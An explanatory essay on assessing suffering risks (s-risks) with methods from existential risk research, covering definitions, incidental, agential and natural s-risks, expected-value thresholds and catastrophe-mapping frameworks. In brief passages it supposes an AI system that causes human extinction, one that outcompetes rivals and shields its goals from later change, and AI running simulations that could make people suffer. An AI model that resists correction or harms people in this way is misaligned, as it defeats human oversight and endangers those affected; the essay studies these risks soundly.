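# Assessing suffering risks with the methods of existential risk research

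## What existential risk and suffering risk are

An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or that something else permanently destroys its long-term potential. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an outcome with vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Existential risk has been a research field since the early 2000s, and researchers have developed methods for classifying catastrophes, estimating the probability of events that have never happened and comparing precautions. The study of suffering risks is newer and far smaller, and its researchers use many of the same methods. Some of these methods work well for suffering risks, but others work badly because the two kinds of outcome are so different.

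In one possible future, an engineered virus kills every human being this century. In another, humanity's descendants settle thousands of star systems and run most of their economy on digital minds. A large share of those minds spend their whole existence in pain, because nobody with power has checked whether they suffer.

To judge the virus, an assessor asks whether it could reach everyone, whether a remnant could rebuild, and what humanity would have gone on to do if it had survived. The last answer matters most, because most of the loss is lives that never begin. To judge the populous future, an assessor asks whether its minds can suffer, how many there are, how bad their suffering is, how long it lasts, and whether anyone inside that civilisation could notice and stop it. The assessor of the virus hopes to protect human survival, whereas most s-risks can only come about if some technological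 civilisation still exists. That civilisation need not be human. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks*, a problem profile by a careers-advice organisation, points out that an AI system could cause human extinction and then carry on developing technology by itself.

### The definitions

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as a risk that, if it came true, would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) kept both parts but specified "premature" extinction and the loss of potential for "desirable future development". Under this wording, the end of a civilisation that had fulfilled its potential and lasted billions of years, until the universe ran down, would not count as an existential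 catastrophe. The word "desirable" also makes the concept partly moral, as Bostrom acknowledges, because applying it requires a judgement about which developments are worth having.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that "humanity" here does not exclude other animals or any beings that succeed Homo sapiens.

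Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity might also survive but never reach what Bostrom's 2013 paper calls technological maturity, a level of productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It might reach maturity but irreversibly waste most of the value it could have achieved, or start well after reaching maturity and later ruin its prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a more concrete example in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people born afterwards have bad lives.

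For suffering risk, a serviceable definition is the one that Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, gave in a talk for newcomers: an adverse outcome would bring "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than Earth has seen to date. Daniel reached it by extending a diagram of Bostrom's. Bostrom sorts risks by scope, from a single person up to all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable up to "crushing", which covers death and permanent ruin. Existential risks fill the corner where both are highest. In a footnote Bostrom remarks that one could extend the axes further, to "cosmic" scope and to "hellish" severity for states much worse than death, and then leaves the idea alone. Daniel's s-risks occupy that unexplored region. (Other authors set the threshold differently, and they disagree about whether every s-risk is also an existential risk.)

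### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering divided s-risks into three types by how the suffering comes about, and later introductions have largely adopted these types.

Incidental s-risks arise as side effects of pursuing other goals. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. According to DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, meat production was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, though its purpose was never to hurt them. A future example might be a scientific project that simulates the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain.

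In an agential s-risk, somebody causes the suffering on purpose, for instance a vengeful ruler with very powerful technology. They may intend the suffering only as a means to something else. Daniel retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a technician wants the digital copy of a woman to run a household. When she refuses, he tries to make her obey by speeding up her sense of time, so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Such treatment would be an s-risk if it happened to trillions of victims across an economy, but a single case is far too small to count.

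Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. The usual example is wild animal suffering across many planets, which a future civilisation could relieve but does not. If settlers carry wildlife to new planets, however, DiGiovanni counts this as an incidental risk, so the same animals on the same planet can fall under either type depending on how they got there. The distinction matters in practice because preventing the incidental risk requires dissuading the settlers, while addressing the natural one requires persuading a civilisation to interfere with nature.

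Conflict is harder to place in this scheme. Parties competing for resources may act in ways that leave everyone worse off and cause great suffering that none of them wanted. 80,000 Hours classifies this as an agential s-risk, whereas Daniel treats it as a separate route. An assessor can use either classification with little loss, provided they use it consistently.

### Expected value

Nobody knows which of these futures will come about, so both literatures compare risks by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom used this to argue that tiny changes in extinction risk are worth a great deal. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length could still follow. Cutting the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶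 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million. The argument also needs two premises that are harder to accept than the arithmetic. Lives that have not begun must count as much as present ones, and two similar lives must be worth exactly twice as much as one.

The matching quantity for s-risks is expected suffering. If outcome *i* has probability *pᵢ* and contains an amount of suffering *Sᵢ*, then

expected suffering = *p₁S₁* + *p₂S₂* + … + *pₙSₙ*

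In a hypothetical example, a reform lowers the chance of an outcome with 100 units of suffering from 2% to 1%, and a treaty lowers the chance of an outcome with 10,000 units from 0.03% to 0.01%. If outcomes with no suffering become more likely by the same amounts, the reform reduces expected suffering by one unit and the treaty reduces it by two, although the treaty changes the probability by only a fiftieth as much.

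That is the basic case for concentrating on the worst outcomes, and it is also where the method is most sensitive to error. If the treaty had lowered the chance from 0.015% instead of 0.03%, it would be worth half a unit and the reform would be the better choice. No one can currently estimate the chance precisely enough to distinguish between those two starting figures.

### Lock-in

Most of what is at stake lies far in the future, and it seems doubtful that anyone can foresee the effects of an action over thousands of years. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. The usual reply appeals to lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to leave. DiGiovanni supposes that the world could soon enter one of two such states, one much more prone to s-risks than the other, and that some action foreseeably makes the safer state more likely. The assessor then only has to predict events until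 the world enters one of the two states, because that state would persist.

This reduces the problem without removing it. Someone still has to work out which state is the dangerous one, and DiGiovanni concedes that this may be very hard, and that it may also be very hard to prevent a gradual drift into a bad state with no clear fork. One of DiGiovanni's main candidates for a fork is the first AI system able to outcompete its rivals and protect its own goals from later change. A second reply to cluelessness, which depends less on forks, is to leave future people better placed to act on what they will know about s-risks by then.

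Lock-in is just as central to existential risk. Ord describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world with an intact but terrible civilisation. Extinction is the easiest of these to recognise as permanent, and an observer can be wrong about whether the others are. Greaves notes, for example, that someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain it would last, however solid the regime looked. Most s-risks share this difficulty, since they leave people or other agents who might change course.

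### Whether happiness can outweigh suffering

Daniel imagines a universe one quarter filled with suffering and three quarters filled with happiness. Is that better than an empty universe?

Classical utilitarianism adds up happiness and subtracts suffering at the same rate. On this view, Daniel's universe is much better than nothing if its happiness and suffering are equally intense. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, to varying degrees. On a weighted view, one unit of suffering cancels *w* units of happiness, so Daniel's universe is worse than nothing once *w* is greater than 3. On a lexical view, which some negative utilitarians hold, no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering, so the proportions are irrelevant.

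DiGiovanni also discusses the Asymmetry, the view that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. If the misery and the happiness in Daniel's universe belong to different beings, the Asymmetry also implies that the empty universe is better. But it does not give suffering priority in general, and someone who accepts it may care as much about making existing people happier as about reducing their suffering.

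These differences matter more for judging extinction risk than for judging s-risks, which all of these views imply we should prevent. Greaves observes that premature extinction is less likely to be bad on a view that gives very strong priority to reducing suffering. She adds that people who doubt that extinction would be terrible will probably still think that some other existential catastrophes would be, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover. For a classical utilitarian, the ranking of the two risks depends mainly on facts, especially how probable the worst outcomes are and how good the future would be without them.

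### Two literatures of unequal size

Scientists warned in the 1950s that nuclear war could cause human extinction, but the study of existential risk as a single subject dates from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which classified nuclear war, asteroids, engineered diseases and badly programmed superintelligence together. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. In 2013 Bostrom argued for maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Ord's book brought the subject to general readers. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Schuster and Woods object that Bostrom defines existential risk so narrowly that mass suffering which humanity survives falls into a lesser category.

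The literature on suffering risks began with Tomasik's (2011) essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which listed ways in which space settlement could multiply suffering: wild animals on new planets, simulations with sentient inhabitants, and "suffering subroutines", parts of large computer programs that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to count as suffering. The last version, from 2019, gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduces, without counting happiness. Tomasik supports this figure with arguments but no model, so it is best read as one person's judgement. He thought people worried about suffering would achieve more by bargaining with supporters of space settlement for safeguards than by opposing it.

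David Althaus and Lukas Gloor discussed the topic more fully in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* in 2016, and Daniel presented it to the effective altruism movement in a talk in Boston the next year. Also in 2017, Kaj Sotala and Gloor published a paper in the journal *Informatica* on how superintelligence might cause s-risks or prevent them. Baumann published his typology in 2018 and his book *Avoiding the Worst* in 2022. DiGiovanni's 2023 guide brings together many of these ideas. Much of this work consists of essays, talks and self-published writing, so its arguments, unlike those in Bostrom's papers, have often not been peer reviewed by a journal.

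In 2017 Daniel knew of only one organisation in effective altruism that focused explicitly on s-risks, his own Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The 80,000 Hours profile from September 2022 lists that centre and Baumann's as the key organisations and estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks. This estimate understates the total effort because it leaves out work that reduces s-risks without focusing on them explicitly. Daniel pointed out that some AI safety work lowers both existential and s-risks, and DiGiovanni mentions that people who try to reduce political polarisation to improve government may lower s-risks without having heard of them.

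### The steps of an assessment

Assessing a particular s-risk involves several steps. The order below is natural because most steps need the result of the previous one, though the assessor will sometimes have to return to an earlier step.

1. Decide which outcomes count as s-risks, and how they relate to existential catastrophes.
2. Map the chain of events that could lead from the present world to such an outcome.
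3. Look for risk factors, conditions that make many different bad outcomes more likely or more severe, since any single scenario will almost certainly be wrong in its details.
4. Estimate the probability, for events with no precedent.
5. Estimate the severity: how many beings would suffer, how intensely and for how long.
6. Check what a proposed intervention does to s-risks and to extinction risk, because an action that lowers one may raise the other.
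7. Decide how to divide effort between the two risks, given the probabilities, the costs and one's moral view.

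## Defining which outcomes count

### The grid and its far corner

The usual definition of an s-risk comes from a grid that Bostrom drew for existential risks, and it keeps some of the grid's assumptions. The 2002 version had six cells, classifying risks as personal, local or global in scope and as "endurable" or "terminal" in intensity. Terminal risks kill their victims or cripple them permanently, so a lifetime in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people went into the same column as death. Bostrom's 2013 version has more cells. In it, the loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and crushing.

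The grid still put death and permanent misery in the same column. Daniel separated them because some lives seem worse than no life at all. His example was a hen in a battery cage, whose life many people think is so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. He placed s-risks at roughly the severity of factory farming but with a far larger scope. Nothing on the extended grid is more severe or larger in scope, so he called s-risks "the worst existential risks". He also warned his audience not to conclude that preventing them must be the best thing to do, since the two axes don't measure how likely a risk is or how easily anyone could reduce it.

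Daniel changed the scope axis as well as the severity axis. For Bostrom, a catastrophe of "cosmic" scope would leave the part of the universe within our reach permanently unable to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Daniel uses the word for a threat to all sentient life in the universe, so his definition concerns the number of victims rather than the absence of future beings.

The grid also works best when a risk affects everyone in its population about equally. It has no single cell for an example in Althaus and Gloor's 2016 essay, in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. If the population at risk is everybody, the scope is cosmic but the average harm is tiny, because only one being in ten billion is unhappy. If the population is only the unhappy beings, the harm may be hellish, and there are still vastly more of them than could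 ever live on Earth. Althaus and Gloor classified the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk.

### A shortfall and an amount

The example is awkward because "loss of potential" measures a shortfall from the best future available, while an s-risk definition refers to an amount of suffering. Similarly, a very large, excellent school may have more bullied pupils than a small, terrible one, so an inspector's ranking of the two would depend on the measure used.

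Bostrom defines his classes of existential catastrophe by how humanity's future falls short of its potential. In 2013 he named them human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, replacing the "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" of his earlier paper. Stagnation includes a collapse with no recovery, a levelling-off far below technological maturity, and an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity but wastes it. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have no consciousness. A galaxy full of tortured minds also achieves little of the possible value, so it belongs in the same class. This class is far too coarse for assessing s-risks because it groups futures without conscious beings with futures full of suffering.

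Whether every s-risk is an existential risk depends on what humanity's "potential" includes. If it means a future free of severe suffering, any s-risk would destroy it and so be an existential risk. The wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* (ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish) reaches the same conclusion from Bostrom's original wording. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects it as a general rule, because if great happiness can outweigh the suffering, a future may contain an s-risk and still fulfil humanity's potential. The post is right that the answer varies with one's moral view. But both sides would agree that all the wiki entry's examples of s-risks, such as a universe filled with experiences of severe suffering, are existential risks.

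The post also distinguishes s-risks from global catastrophes. A global catastrophe is often loosely defined as serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses as clear cases. An s-risk could occur without either, particularly if the victims are not human. An assessor who searches for sudden spikes in deaths or economic losses could therefore miss some of the largest s-risks.

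### How much suffering is enough

Daniel's original requirement, vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far, can be called the historical threshold. Its advantage is that an assessor can apply it without forecasting the rest of the future. However, nobody knows how much suffering has already occurred. If insects can suffer, the total is far larger than if only vertebrates can, so the threshold is also higher.

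The more serious complaint is that the threshold is too low for a very large civilisation. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one critic compared two intergalactic societies, a near-utopia where one person in a hundred billion gets a headache each year and a society where everyone is constantly tortured. With enough people, both contain more suffering than Earth's whole history, so both count as s-risks.

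The critic then applied the same rule to lost value. A civilisation that could settle 10²⁰ star systems might lose one of them because of a delay of a few minutes. That star system might hold far more value than Earth has ever contained, yet nobody would call the delay an existential catastrophe. Bostrom avoids calling it one by comparing a loss with what the future could have held, and the critic wanted a definition of s-risks that made a similar comparison.

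Another participant called this a fair critique but replied that "existential risk" is just as frustrating a category for people who prioritize suffering. The term covers both extinction and permanent dystopia, and these people consider permanent dystopia enormously worse. The critic had placed all existential catastrophes in roughly the same range of importance, which makes sense only on some moral views.

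Both complaints seem correct. Daniel's wording requires "severe" suffering, which excludes headaches, but the problem returns if we replace each headache with a year of torture. The critic's point also holds for someone who cares only about suffering. If the two societies were about equally likely and equally easy to prevent, this person would put almost all their effort into preventing the one with universal torture.

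By 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk had changed its definition. Its introduction to Daniel's talk now describes s-risks as involving suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering. In a comment on *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Lukas Gloor gave two reasons for the change. The first was that calling a near-utopia with occasional headaches an s-risk had put readers off, because it unintentionally suggested that the whole future ought to be prevented. The second was that the old wording included outcomes too minor to be a practical priority even for people strongly focused on suffering, which could make s-risks in general look unimportant.

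Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance to a galaxy of 10³⁵ miserable beings and expects very little suffering otherwise. Expected future suffering is then 10³³ miserable lives. The 10²⁵ unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example amount to a hundred-millionth of that, so under this relative threshold they no longer count as an s-risk.

The disadvantage is that the classification now depends on a forecast. A future with 10³¹ miserable beings would contain 1% of the expected suffering, so the assessor might reasonably leave it out. If a treaty then cut the chance of the miserable galaxy to one in a million, expected suffering would fall to about 10²⁹, and the same future would contain a hundred times that amount. This change in classification is sensible for setting priorities, because the smaller danger now makes up more of the remaining expected suffering. But two assessors who agree on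 every detail of an outcome can still disagree about whether it is an s-risk if their forecasts differ.

Taken literally, the relative threshold has no minimum either. The worst possible future always contains at least as much suffering as the expected one, so something would count as an s-risk even if the worst possible future involved only minor suffering. It is safer to use both tests, with the historical threshold as a minimum and the relative threshold to decide which of the remaining outcomes deserve attention.

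Another term, hyperexistential risk, is meant for the very worst outcomes. ignoranceprior and colleagues define it as the risk of "fates worse than death" on an astronomical scale. They suggest that all s-risks arguably qualify, but are unsure whether all hyperexistential risks are s-risks. Which outcomes qualify depends largely on whether individual lives or the outcome as a whole must be worse than death. In a mostly happy galaxy with 10²⁵ tortured inhabitants, each victim's life may be worse than death even though the galaxy as a whole is not. The term is more useful if it applies to the whole outcome, because the critic of the historical threshold then has a separate word for hellish futures.

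### Expected value as a definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested definitions of existential catastrophe on two hypothetical dictatorships. In the first, a totalitarian regime controls Earth with no chance of escape, and thousands of years later a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, although the takeover did most of the damage. Bostrom's definition puts the catastrophe at the takeover. In the second, there is a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was never permanent.

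Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units, and a takeover leaves a 10% chance of full recovery and otherwise nothing of value. The takeover cuts expected value to 10. If the chance of recovery later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe, which destroys the remaining 10. If people recover instead, expected value rises back to 100, a large gain that they call an "existential eucatastrophe".

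This suits s-risks well, since a civilisation might later rescue the victims of even a seemingly permanent hell. But the definition requires a scale of value, and Greaves shows how much depends on it. She uses painless extinction as a benchmark. Let *E* be the expected value of the future now, *E*(C) its expected value if event C happens, and *E*(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

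*E* − *E*(C) > *α*(*E* − *E*(X))

where *α* stands for "a large fraction". Greaves suggests that 90% would be reasonable, and so would 50%.

With *E* = 100, *E*(X) = 0 and *α* = 0.9, an event must cause a loss of more than 90 units to qualify. Stagnation worth 1 unit is a loss of 99, and a galaxy of misery worth −500 is a loss of 600. Both qualify, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them even though the second loss is about six times the first.

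The formula fails altogether for a pessimist with a suffering-focused view. Suppose this person values the expected future at −20 and extinction at 0. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × (−20) = −18. A reform that improves the future from −20 to −15 makes the left-hand side −5, which is greater than −18, so the reform counts as an existential catastrophe. Painless extinction makes the left-hand side −20, so it does not count. Greaves recognises that the benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, and that people who doubt this need a different one. For an assessor of s-risks, the obvious replacement is an amount of suffering, as in the thresholds above.

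Greaves also considers whether an event must cause the loss or only reveal it, and prefers a definition based on what the event would bring about, so that bad news is not itself a catastrophe. If the subjects of a dictatorship discover that it has secretly become permanent, their estimate of the future falls sharply, but the discovery has not made anything worse. The same distinction applies to s-risks. If a society discovers that its digital workers have been in pain for a century, estimates of suffering go up, but the discovery probably reduces actual suffering by allowing someone to stop it.

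In another hypothetical case, a sadist creates so many tortured people this century that they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, and life afterwards returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as from extinction, but Greaves suggests that existential risk researchers might exclude the case by requiring permanence, partly because it is so unrealistic. Under Daniel's definition, which does not require permanence, the case would clearly be an s-risk, because the later recovery would not reduce the amount of torture.

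### The moral assumptions in a definition

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the standard definitions of existential risk contain a moral outlook that few people share. They call it the techno-utopian approach and identify three beliefs behind it: total utilitarianism, transhumanism (which values the development of enhanced, posthuman life) and strong longtermism (which often gives effects on the far future priority over the needs of people alive today). Their clearest example is stagnation. Bostrom's scheme would class a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, along with near-term extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find it strange to put those two futures in one category. They admit that evidence on public opinion is thin and that an unpopular view may still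 be correct.

Ord's definition seems more neutral than Bostrom's because it leaves "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. Making humanity safe also requires choices between values, since a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger while others fear faster progress. They argue that abstract wording can hide such value commitments, whereas Bostrom states his explicitly, which at least makes them easy to challenge. They also consider the definitions too vague for repeatable risk assessment, because the wording doesn't specify how much potential must be lost or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent.

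Bostrom anticipated part of this criticism in 2013, when he wrote that extinction and stagnation rest on descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require value judgements. He compared existential risk with democracy, noting that anyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, though harder cases may call for a normative judgement. He also denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one such catastrophe might prevent a worse one. This answers only some of the criticism. Whether a civilisation has reached technological maturity may be a factual question, but making maturity the test requires a value judgement, and Bostrom treats stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction.

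His argument from moral uncertainty is stronger. We may be badly wrong about what is valuable, so we have reason to preserve our ability to find out and change course, which an existential catastrophe would destroy. People with very different values can accept this as a reason to prevent extinction. The argument is less useful for s-risks, because a civilisation that keeps all its options open also keeps the terrible ones. Cremer and Kemp similarly observe that the options worth keeping are presumably the morally valuable ones, which someone still has to identify.

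Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would do much to settle disagreements about value. People might agree on which events count as existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad they are, or the other way round, and she sees no clear advantage in either. She would use the evaluative concept to identify which events are worth studying, then analyse those events, such as particular lock-in scenarios, in more descriptive terms. In practice this is close to Cremer and Kemp's recommendation to separate the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society from the scientific study of how catastrophes happen. They add that this separation would have a practical benefit, because journalists repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

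S-risk definitions are open to the same charge, though less so. They do not assume that anyone should want to settle space or become posthuman, and almost everyone agrees that suffering is bad, other things being equal. In a note, Cremer and Kemp suggest starting from dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and a galaxy full of suffering is a very clear case. But an assessor still has to decide whether insects and digital minds count, and whether many moderate pains can together be worse than a few extreme ones. The historical threshold also includes futures that most moral theories would welcome. The complaint about vagueness applies in full, because neither "vastly exceeding" nor "significant" is quantified.

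### Four futures under each definition

The differences are easiest to see in a worked example with four hypothetical futures.

- **Painless extinction:** everyone dies in their sleep this century and leaves no successors.
- **Stagnation:** a billion people at a time live mostly decent lives on Earth for a billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives in all, with little technological progress.
- **Happy galaxy:** humanity's descendants include 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones.
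- **Galaxy of misery:** humanity's descendants include 10³⁵ miserable beings and no happy ones, with no prospect of change.

Suppose the assessor is a classical utilitarian for whom one happy life cancels one miserable life. They give the happy galaxy a 10% chance and the galaxy of misery a 1% chance, and divide the rest between the other two futures. Expected value is then about 9 × 10³³ happy lives, and expected suffering is about 10³³ miserable lives. The table shows whether each future meets each definition.

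| Definition | Painless extinction | Stagnation | Happy galaxy | Galaxy of misery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bostrom's loss of potential | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's loss of expected value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Historical threshold for s-risks | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Relative threshold for s-risks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hyperexistential risk, judged by the whole outcome | No | No | No | Yes |

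It is unclear whether the stagnant future qualifies. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. If only 1% of the 10¹⁶ people in that future suffered severely, they would outnumber all past humans a thousand to one, so stagnation could pass the historical threshold if only human suffering counted. But if wild animals count too, they have already suffered for hundreds of millions of years, and the suffering of another billion years might not vastly exceed that. Daniel's phrase "on a cosmic scale" would probably exclude a single planet anyway, but the exclusion would then rest on that phrase rather than on the comparison with Earth's history.

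Some of these answers change for someone who cares only about suffering. Painless extinction is still an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because his definition includes every premature extinction, even a benign one. But it is no longer a loss of expected value, because it prevents an expected 10³³ miserable lives. The happy galaxy is also a gain for this person, because it contains 10²⁵ miserable lives, far fewer than the expected 10³³.

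The plain extinction definition is the most useful for estimating probabilities, because people can apply it without first agreeing on what a good future is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate. Their expected-value definition is better for comparing policies with partial or reversible effects, if the assessor states the moral weights. The historical threshold suits a first search for possible s-risks, when missing one is worse than including too many. The relative threshold is more useful for deciding where to spend money and research time. Hyperexistential risk is the safest term in discussions between people with different values, since nearly all of them would want to avoid the galaxy of misery.

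## Mapping how an outcome could come about

After deciding which outcomes count, the assessor works out how one could come about. Each step along the way is a point where somebody might intervene. Existential risk researchers have published several frameworks for mapping these steps, and three of them differ enough to be worth comparing. All three work well on an asteroid impact, so it is a good example for learning them.

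### An asteroid in three frameworks

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a catastrophe into the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads, and people's failure to prevent or limit it. The paper calls a system critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from basic physical conditions, through cells and organs, to ecosystems, food supplies and health care. In the asteroid example, nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid, and its impact spreads dust around the world that blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply.

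The benefit comes from classifying several threats in the same way. Volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could also block sunlight, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases and may deserve more attention than any one of these threats would justify. Asking how prevention fails also helps distinguish scenarios that look alike. A pandemic that starts because a government underfunds veterinary surveillance calls for a different policy from one that starts with a laboratory leak.

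Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of a 2018 article, write risk as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness within human society, and exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake threatens a town only if the town stands in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can fail. In the asteroid example, the asteroid is the hazard, our need for regular harvests is a vulnerability, and living on a planet that asteroids sometimes hit is the exposure. The multiplication is schematic because the three factors have no established units.

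Most of the article concerns vulnerability, which Liu and colleagues sort by how it arises. Some vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food. Others come from omission, such as the lack of an asteroid defence programme, or from negligence, such as centralising a country's electricity grid so much that a solar flare could disable it. People also keep some on purpose. For example, governments keep nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning because this strengthens deterrence, even though it makes accidental war more likely. The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow collapses in which a minor shock is enough to bring down a fragile society.

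Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, start from the defences. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. Let *c* be the chance that a risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience. The chance of extinction is

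*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

With hypothetical values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02, *p* is 0.001. Taking 0.05 off *c* halves *p*, while taking 0.05 off *g* reduces it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three chances they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 1 and almost impossible to reduce, so the money should go to deflection and food security. Where all three layers can be improved, the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, so a planner with a large budget does best to split it among them.

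They also classify each risk by how it gets past each layer. A virus released by terrorists is "malicious" in origin, "cascading" in how it grows, and a "vector" risk in its last phase, because people carry it to every place where people live. The asteroid is "natural", "large" and a "habitat" risk.

None of these tools was designed to cover s-risks, so the places where they fail to do so are not mistakes in the original work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explicitly leave aside every existential risk other than extinction, although one of them, Max Daniel, gave the 2017 talk on s-risks.

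### Causes, motives and victims

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) starts from what the agents involved want, a question that does not arise for an asteroid impact. Its division into incidental, agential and natural s-risks, described earlier, is more helpful when read alongside the motives listed under each heading.

In incidental s-risks, the agents either don't care about the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the necessary sacrifices. This difference affects which solutions would work. A painless method that costs slightly more might win over people who mind the suffering a little, but people who don't care will switch only if it is cheaper or better. Baumann names productivity, information and entertainment as goals that such agents might pursue. To get information, an advanced AI system might run many simulations of people to predict how they will behave. As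 for entertainment, violent video games have no victims today, but they would if their characters could feel.

The motives behind agential s-risks include sadism, hatred of another group and the wish for revenge. These motives can combine in an escalating war, where one side might also try to make the other yield by threatening the worst outcome it can bring about. Baumann thinks the danger is greater when powerful people are narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic.

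Agential s-risks fit the existing frameworks best. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues already have one class for small groups that want to do widespread damage and another for large groups in conflict. They also warn that someone trying to kill everybody could anticipate survival plans and work around them. A torturer could do the same with rescue plans. But the two cases differ in what counts as success, because a few thousand people in a hidden shelter would defeat an attempt at extinction but make almost no difference to a regime that was torturing billions of others.

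Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other two types. Nobody has observed alien life, so there is no evidence that anything like wild animal suffering is common in the universe, and he sees little reason to expect a huge new natural source of suffering. The blog post *On extinction risk, commons risk, and "natural" disasters* objects to the natural class in the defence-in-depth scheme on the grounds that natural processes create hazards, but whether a hazard becomes a disaster depends on what people do or fail to do. The same objection could also be made to Baumann's category. He partly agrees with it, saying in a footnote that where natural suffering already exists, the "risk" is that we won't do what we could to reduce it.

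That footnote is close to a distinction between s-risks by action and by omission. An abstract of the 2018 version of Baumann's typology lists this distinction, but his 2022 update no longer uses it. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish between omission, negligence and intention, but only for the ways in which humanity leaves itself vulnerable, so their distinction doesn't cover a failure to protect anyone else.

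Baumann also separates known from unknown s-risks. He suspects that the scenarios described so far might account for only a small fraction of the total, and compares our position to that of medieval scholars, who could not have foreseen the atomic bomb. The existential risk frameworks partly cover this. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have classes for harm that the people causing it don't foresee, such as the harm from asbestos, which was widely used before anyone realised it caused health problems. Baumann's unknown s-risks are scenarios that nobody has thought of. If researchers had written about a danger but the engineers creating it had never heard of it, it would be a known risk in Baumann's sense, even though Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would class it as unforeseen.

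Avin and colleagues come closer with a search method. They place eight familiar scenarios in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms, then suggest exploring the neglected combinations. They admit that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises. The grid has a more basic fault for s-risks. Every row is a system that humans need to survive, so a search could miss any future in which humans do well and others suffer.

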